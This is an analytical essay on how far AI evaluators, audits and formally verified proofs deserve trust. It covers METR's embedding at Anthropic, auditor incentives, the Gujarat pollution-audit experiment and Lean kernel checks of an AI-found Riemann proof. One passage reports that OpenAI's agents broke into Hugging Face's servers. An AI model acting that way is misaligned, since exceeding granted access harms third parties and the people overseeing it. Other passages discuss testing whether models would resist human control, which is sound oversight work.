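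A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work under such an arrangement. The six staff had company computers and desks, and *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed including embedded evaluators in future legislation.

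Critics mainly fear capture, in which evaluators come to see things as the company does. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expected redactions to depend more on politics and commerce than on technical need.

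Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is also generous, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers, while METR can only publish its findings and, if necessary, stop working with the company.

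Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators are valuable but worries that the science isn't yet developed enough to support talk of auditing. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about this that an auditor could prove wrong. Cotra wants the evidence to be more open so that researchers can develop such standards.

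METR's November reviews are some evidence against capture. An evaluator that had adopted Anthropic's view would probably not have told the public how much the company had redacted, or that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But the six had been working there for only about three weeks, which is too little time to form friendships that could bias them. Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce the terms against removing unfavorable findings, because almost anything inside an AI company can be called "proprietary". METR can see what was redacted, so its right to tell readers when a conclusion depends on hidden evidence may protect them more than Anthropic's promise not to remove unfavorable findings.

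### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the two-page document, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior. Both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

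The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each company should also form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

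The commitments remain voluntary, and none sets a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen a model. Since the auditors report to the board, the company could also complete an audit without the public learning the result. In January, readers will therefore need to know what each auditor may see and publish, as well as the name of the firm.

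### The cryptography findings

Sometimes a company is willing to show its evidence but cannot do so safely. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026), the companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They described the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

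Anthropic and OpenAI both gain from looking capable, so readers need other reasons to believe them, and the US government had already given one. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both might be true if, for example, an attack would take years to develop but some of the secrets must be kept for decades. An outsider can't confirm this without knowing what the companies found.

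The NSA has no AI model to sell, and its specialists should know how to judge such a claim. If they worked through the mathematics themselves, their warning is strong evidence, because they had a real chance of finding a mistake. If they relied mainly on what the companies told them, they were repeating the companies' claim, and their warning is much weaker evidence.

The two companies' agreement is also difficult to weigh. If they found the same flaw separately, each finding would be good evidence for the other, but the statement doesn't make clear whether they did. Their plans are easier to interpret. Both had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. The work is expensive, so they are unlikely to do it only for publicity, though so far they have only promised to do it.

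If the companies can carry out an attack in practice, they could offer stronger evidence without publishing a method. A sceptical cryptographer could create a new secret key and challenge them to recover it. A correct answer would be convincing because nobody could guess such a key. But the challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would not work for a flaw that only reduced an attack from a trillion years to a million, which cryptographers would still take seriously.

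The companies could also have posted their mathematics in encrypted form, as First Proof did with its answers. This would have let them prove later what they knew in December, but it would not have helped readers who want to know now whether the mathematics is correct.

In their statement, the companies say that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". These algorithms had presumably earned trust that way, yet the companies say the weaknesses had always been there. The experts who had tried and failed to break the algorithms were honest witnesses, but they had all missed those weaknesses.

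## Why some evaluators are believed and others are not

Few people can judge the mathematics behind a claim that encryption has been broken, or the statistics behind a claim that AI has doubled the speed of research, so they have to judge whoever vouches for it. Boyle's contemporaries relied largely on social rank. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) looked for a more reasonable way for a non-expert to choose between two experts who disagree. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman accepted that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons, but thought they could still have good reasons to believe one expert's case is better than another's.

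### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for deciding which experts to trust: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five apply to AI evaluators, though some are much easier to use than others.

A non-expert usually can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, but can follow how a dispute goes. Goldman takes it as a sign, though not proof, that one side knows more when it answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. After METR objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not supported its conclusion about automated research, Anthropic planned changes to the report. A reader who understood neither document could still see that Anthropic had given way. Speed and polish are less reliable signs, because practised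 debaters and coached witnesses have them whether or not they are right.

Agreement from a second expert sometimes adds no evidence, even when that expert is reliable. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is right as often as the guru, but adds no evidence. The same can be true of an evaluator who sometimes disagrees. If a second evaluator endorses 80% of the first one's correct verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1. If it reads the first evaluator's reasoning critically, and endorses 90% of the correct verdicts but only 60% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports can therefore add evidence even though METR starts from Anthropic's documents, provided METR would have caught some of the mistakes.

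Goldman treats formal credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts give them to people who have mastered the established methods. A credential is only as good as those methods. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental-health professions, which had plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, doubtful expertise. AI evaluators have hardly any credentials of their own. A doctorate or a job at a leading AI company shows that someone understands models, but not that they can audit a company.

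Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman's example is a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. This difference could have arisen without anybody lying, since interests can distort sincere opinions too, and the companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they expected to do well. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. For example, everyone who tests AI for a living benefits if funders believe that AI needs testing, so consulting a second evaluator would not correct for that bias.

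Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can check an astronomer's prediction. People can check some findings about AI models in the same way. When Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection 70B fell short of its maker's claims, anyone could download the model and test it.

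Judgements of catastrophic risk are much harder to check afterwards. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk from a model at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence favors the first evaluator by a ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. After ten such models without a catastrophe, the ratio would be only about 2.6.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up Goldman's problem because it doubts that such methods reliably make a non-expert's judgement better justified. The objection is more convincing for disputes about catastrophic risk, where evaluators have almost no track record to compare, than for a test score that other people can reproduce.

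### When a false report does not pay

An evaluator's reputation is a reason to believe it only if it would lose something by lying. A false report does not pay if:

gain from the false report < chance of exposure × value of the business lost

Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million of future business and would lose all of it if someone exposed a false report. A client offers $200,000 for a favorable report on an unsafe model. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the client is offering. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is only $100,000, so lying is profitable. The expected loss equals the client's offer when the chance of exposure is 4%.

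A client that chooses its own evaluator doesn't need to bribe it for a favorable report, because the client can hire someone else next time. If an evaluator would lose $1 million of future work from that client by giving an honest but unfavorable report, it has as much incentive to lie as if it had been offered a $1 million bribe. The incentive is stronger if some other clients also want a lenient evaluator, since they won't leave when they learn that it lied.

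| Situation | Gain from lying | Business lost if exposed | Chance of exposure needed to deter lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client offers a single bribe | $0.2 million | $5 million | 4% |
| The client drops evaluators who criticize it | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
| The same, and half of the evaluator's business comes from clients who want leniency | $1 million | $2.5 million | 40% |

An evaluator who lies is likely to be exposed if outsiders can repeat the test on a public model, but much less likely if the report is based on confidential records that nobody else will see. Many evaluators would be honest even without the risk of exposure, out of conscience or fear of the law. That risk also deters only deliberate lies, since an evaluator who sincerely sees things as the client does will not weigh it.

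### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists found a market much like the one in the last row of this table. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

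Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, about half of them chosen at random for the new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in this half and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. If the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified 15 readings had a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) that none of them would be rechecked. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

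Toward the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
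| Rechecked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This is good evidence that the new system changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

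Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the difference.

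The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for violations of less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that change wasn't randomized. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If auditors were checked but not assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency would still win them customers. The experiment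 lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later with the same instruments, and a large disagreement suggests that one team made a mistake. No comparable check exists for whether a model would resist human control. The experiment could also draw on dozens of auditing firms, whereas few organizations can examine a leading AI model in depth. Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity, and an honest report on an AI company may change little if nobody can impose a similar penalty.

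### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. In January, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained that the contract had forbidden earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems and solutions it received.

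The funding alone was a modest reason for doubt, because professional mathematicians' time is expensive and an AI company was an obvious customer for a hard test. The secrecy did more damage because it kept readers from deciding how far to discount the record score. It also gave them reason to wonder what other contracts might forbid.

Epoch's later conduct is better evidence of its independence than any assurance. It published its own test result for o3 even though the score was far below the one OpenAI had announced. An evaluator trying to protect its funder would probably have kept quiet. Epoch also reported separate scores for the problems OpenAI could see and those it couldn't, so readers could check for an unfair advantage themselves.

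### Evaluators' beliefs and friendships

Evaluators can also be biased for reasons other than money. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. Supporters of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many consider advanced AI a grave danger.

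Critics have also objected to evaluators' ties to AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and METR investigated. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and it has said it takes no money from the leading AI companies. METR's reply addresses the most specific complaint, but not the broader one that people in this field tend to know each other. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models.

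The two complaints suggest opposite biases. An evaluator who fears AI might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at a company might play it down. Readers can't assume these biases cancel out, but they can ask which bias a finding would fit. Suppose an anxious evaluator calls 60% of safe models safe, but only 5% of dangerous ones, and warns about the rest. A warning is then 2.4 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (0.95/0.40), while a reassurance is 12 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (0.60/0.05).

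METR's reassurance about catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models should therefore be credible to anyone who thinks METR is alarmist, and its warning about the early-warning threshold to anyone who thinks METR is too friendly with Anthropic.

Ordinary businesses that replaced these evaluators would have different interests. The defense contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. The complaint is reasonable, but Booz Allen stands to gain if customers agree with it.

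### A government tester and the White House

A government laboratory has no AI model to sell and doesn't depend on a company's fees. The United States has a small one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

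The story relied on two anonymous former officials, which would be weak evidence by itself. But a month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That report cited a White House official. Former officials and a current one probably have different motives for talking to reporters, so their agreement makes it more likely that CAISSI was being drawn closer to the president's staff.

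Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it the attention and money it lacks. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of its parent institute as acting director. The White House official quoted by The Information gave a more practical reason for the move, poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

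CAISSI had also stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began to ask why, so the move planned in October can't be the reason. White House officials may have been involved earlier, since The Information reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited two of them to help manage the center about six months before. The timing doesn't show who stopped the reports or why.

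Altered results are a greater concern for readers than suppressed ones. A power to block bad results, such as a company's veto over a review, would keep warnings from readers but leave published favorable results as believable as before. If officials can rewrite results, even the favorable ones become doubtful. Publishing the test data would help with both problems. ABC News makes a comparison with the government's car-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

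### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

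*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain what the researchers had done. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

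Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule about confidential material, and an employee who works with an evaluator can break it while trying to do the job well. The researchers want to clear their names and OpenAI wants to defend its decision, so neither is a neutral witness. An outsider would need to see the rule and the messages to judge the two accounts.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken future evaluations of OpenAI. Suppose an employee who knew of a serious fault would tell an evaluator about it 60% of the time. The employee is then 2.5 times as likely to report no fault when there is none as when they know of one (1/0.4). If fear of dismissal lowers that 60% to 20%, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the evaluator learns much less from a reassuring interview. The three researchers said they worried that former colleagues had become afraid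 to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rule, with examples of what employees may tell an outside evaluator.

### Paying, accrediting and assigning evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system like the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The memo slightly overstates the problem in saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select, since academics and government institutes also test models. But it is right that companies usually decide which outsiders get the best access.

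Pooled funding would stop a company from punishing an auditor by withholding its fee, but companies could choose whether to join. If five companies each paid a fifth of the cost, one that disliked its audit could leave and cut the budget by 20%. A compulsory fee would solve this but would require a law, and Curi found a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon. Evaluators can raise money from donors instead, though donors may have strong views about AI too.

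Accreditation would give auditors something valuable to lose, which makes lying less attractive. It also requires a standard to judge them by. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still very difficult to build, and that experts don't agree on the main risks. An accrediting body might therefore require methods that nobody has shown to work, and exclude newcomers with better ones. Accreditation doesn't guarantee honesty either, since many of the officially certified auditors in Gujarat invented their readings.

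If a third party assigned auditors, they would no longer be rewarded for leniency, because a company could not hire whoever had been most lenient with its competitors. But random assignment works only if there are enough capable auditors, and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that learning takes a lot of work, though these would also give auditors more time to make friends at the company. Companies may also resist random assignment. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no other audit market where someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor. Even a milder proposal to make US companies change auditors regularly failed in 2002, despite support from three former heads of the financial regulator.

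Whoever assigns the auditors must also be independent. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and it wants Congress to make sure those agencies can still oversee private auditors. But a White House that can influence CAISSI might also influence a federal clearinghouse. Choosing auditors by public lottery would make interference harder, though officials could still decide who was entered.

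The random rechecks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. A second team could repeat a fifth of an evaluator's tests, chosen after the evaluator has submitted its results. For judgements of risk, the second team could examine the same evidence and record its own verdict before reading the evaluator's.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A competitor would gain from finding a fault, so its approval would be strong evidence, while its complaints would be weaker evidence. Companies would probably refuse, because a thorough review would reveal their most valuable secrets to the people most able to copy them.

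## What formal proof settles and what it leaves to people

Anyone can check a mathematical proof without trusting the person who wrote it, and the theorem is true if the proof is valid, even if its author is a known liar. When a company reports that its model solved 83% of a set of problems, readers have to consider the company's interests and record. A developer who could prove an evaluation claim as mathematicians prove theorems would have little need for witnesses.

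### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. As Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), people could in theory check one by hand, but it has so many steps that they generally use a computer. The proof's author writes a statement and a derivation in a language with exact rules. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step of the derivation only if it follows from earlier ones by one of the rules.

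Suppose the only rules for addition are that n + 0 = n and that n + next(m) = next(n + m), where next(m) is the number after m. A derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 then has four steps:

1. 2 + 2 = next(2 + 1), by the second rule, because 2 is next(1).
2. 2 + 1 = next(2 + 0), by the second rule, because 1 is next(0).
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by the first rule.
4. 2 + 2 = next(next(2)), by substituting steps 2 and 3 into step 1, and next(next(2)) is 4.

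The kernel only compares symbols with patterns. If the last line ended in 5, it would reject the derivation.

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular system of this kind among mathematicians. A person or an AI writes a shorter version of the proof, and other software expands it into steps as small as these. The kernel checks every expanded step, so mistakes in them do no harm. Authors can also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library.

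Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

A proof checker's kernel can be treated as one more witness. Suppose it accepts every valid proof, but a bug makes it accept one invalid proof in 10,000. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, whatever the author's reputation. This holds only if the author isn't searching for invalid proofs that the kernel accepts.

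### Why De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected verification to fail

In the 1970s, many computer scientists hoped to prove that programs do what they are supposed to do, an approach they called program verification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that supporters of this approach misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe theorems. A mathematician with a new proof tells colleagues about it and sketches it on a napkin. If they find it plausible, the mathematician circulates a draft and referees read it. Other people restate the theorem in their own terms and use it in their own work. The community considers the theorem established only after it has survived all this.

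Checking a proof can be slow. A published proof of the four-color theorem stood for 11 years before anyone found its fatal flaw. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it, but his argument was wrong. De Millo and colleagues also described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group got the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered.

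De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications can't go through this process because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer learns that the program matches its specification, but not what happens when somebody uses it in a way the specification didn't cover.

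They also objected that translating what people want from a program into a formal specification is necessarily informal, and that the specification is a useful check only if it is written independently of the program. In practice, they said, programmers keep changing each to fit the other.

Looking back in *Letter to the Editor*, one critic thought the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. The critic complained that it made readers choose between sensible engineering without any verification and a completely unrealistic view of verification.

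The argument about boredom depended on the prediction that people would have to read verifications, because De Millo and colleagues considered fully automatic verification out of the question. Boredom would be a serious problem for human readers, but a computer can check 20,000 dull lines as easily as 20 interesting ones. The objections about specifications don't depend on that prediction, and they apply to AI proofs today.

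### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument against program verification in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract method, but a running program is part of a physical system, whose behavior they can learn only from experience. A proof that a method of addition is correct doesn't guarantee that an overheating chip will print 4 when asked for 2 + 2. Fetzer was arguing against the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

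Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a parody, since verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare's published claims amounted to such a promise. He had also discussed cruise missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and he suggested that the ten might like to ride along and verify the programs in flight.

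In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise reviewed the calmer replies to Fetzer. One group of critics pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves very nearly like the mathematical function it stands for, and said that verification aims at accurate predictions rather than certainty. Barwise largely agreed, but he also accepted Fetzer's distinction between a mathematical model of the computer, which is what a proof is about, and the machine itself. Only experience can show how well the model fits the machine. The same is true when engineers calculate the load on a bridge, and they have good reasons to trust their models.

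The right answer to Fetzer seems to be that a proof can't remove all doubt about a machine, but it can rule out mistakes in the reasoning. That leaves only the question of whether the machine fits the model, which people can investigate by running the program on several different machines.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong. This one consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without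 a paper.

A person reading 50 lines a minute without sleeping would need about 236 days to read the proof. By the standards of De Millo and colleagues, such a proof should have convinced nobody. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers four questions.

| Question | How people answered it | Mistake this guards against |
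|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib | Proving a different theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | A missing file or a faulty computer |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements | A theorem that only looks the same |
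| Is every step valid? | Several kernels checked the exported proof | A bug in one kernel |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check he ran on computers at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check matters because anyone could add an axiom that assumes the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" the hypothesis in a single line, and Lean's kernel would accept the derivation.

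On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long. Six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's test, which took five hours. Because it rewrites the same proof, it adds less evidence than an unrelated proof would. But it is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and the same reader, working without breaks, could finish it in about 25 hours.

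### Whether the statement means what people think

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a short example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could disprove it in a line or two, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

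The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to trust. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit that proof. The statement therefore met De Millo and colleagues' demand for an independent specification.

Other statements are harder to vet. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. An AI-written proof of it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

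A valid formal proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. An AI that translates an argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean's checker accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers of the written proof can't assume that the computer has checked its argument.

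### Whether the checker can be fooled

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, even though Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a separately written kernel, both accepted it.

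Lean's creator explained how this happened (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The official kernel skipped a check in one place. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but Kumar's test used a week-old copy of Nanoda. The false proof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers fixed theirs an hour after receiving the report.

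If two kernels each accept one invalid proof in 10,000 and their faults are unrelated, both will accept the same invalid proof only once in 100 million. That calculation assumes the invalid proofs are ordinary mistakes. Someone who deliberately looks for an invalid proof that exploits a bug in each kernel can get it past both.

Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda, a second kernel, caught all of them. So a second kernel does help, even though it failed in the most famous case.

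Lean's developers then applied verification to the checkers themselves. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the guarantee still assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program works. To guard against faults in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, which relies on different software. Fetzer would have recognized the problem, and running the same check with different software is a sensible response.

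Claude helped to write both con-leche and the Riemann proof, so con-leche's check of the proof might look like a company auditing itself. Nanoda and Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, both accepted the proof. Con-leche isn't fully independent of the official kernel, since that kernel checked con-leche's own proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

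The Riemann proof could be wrong only if all these kernels accepted it despite a flaw, or if the experts misread a short and familiar statement. Both are extremely unlikely.

### True but not yet understood

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a joint statement on how AI was affecting their field. Tao (2026) reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster could damage the field.

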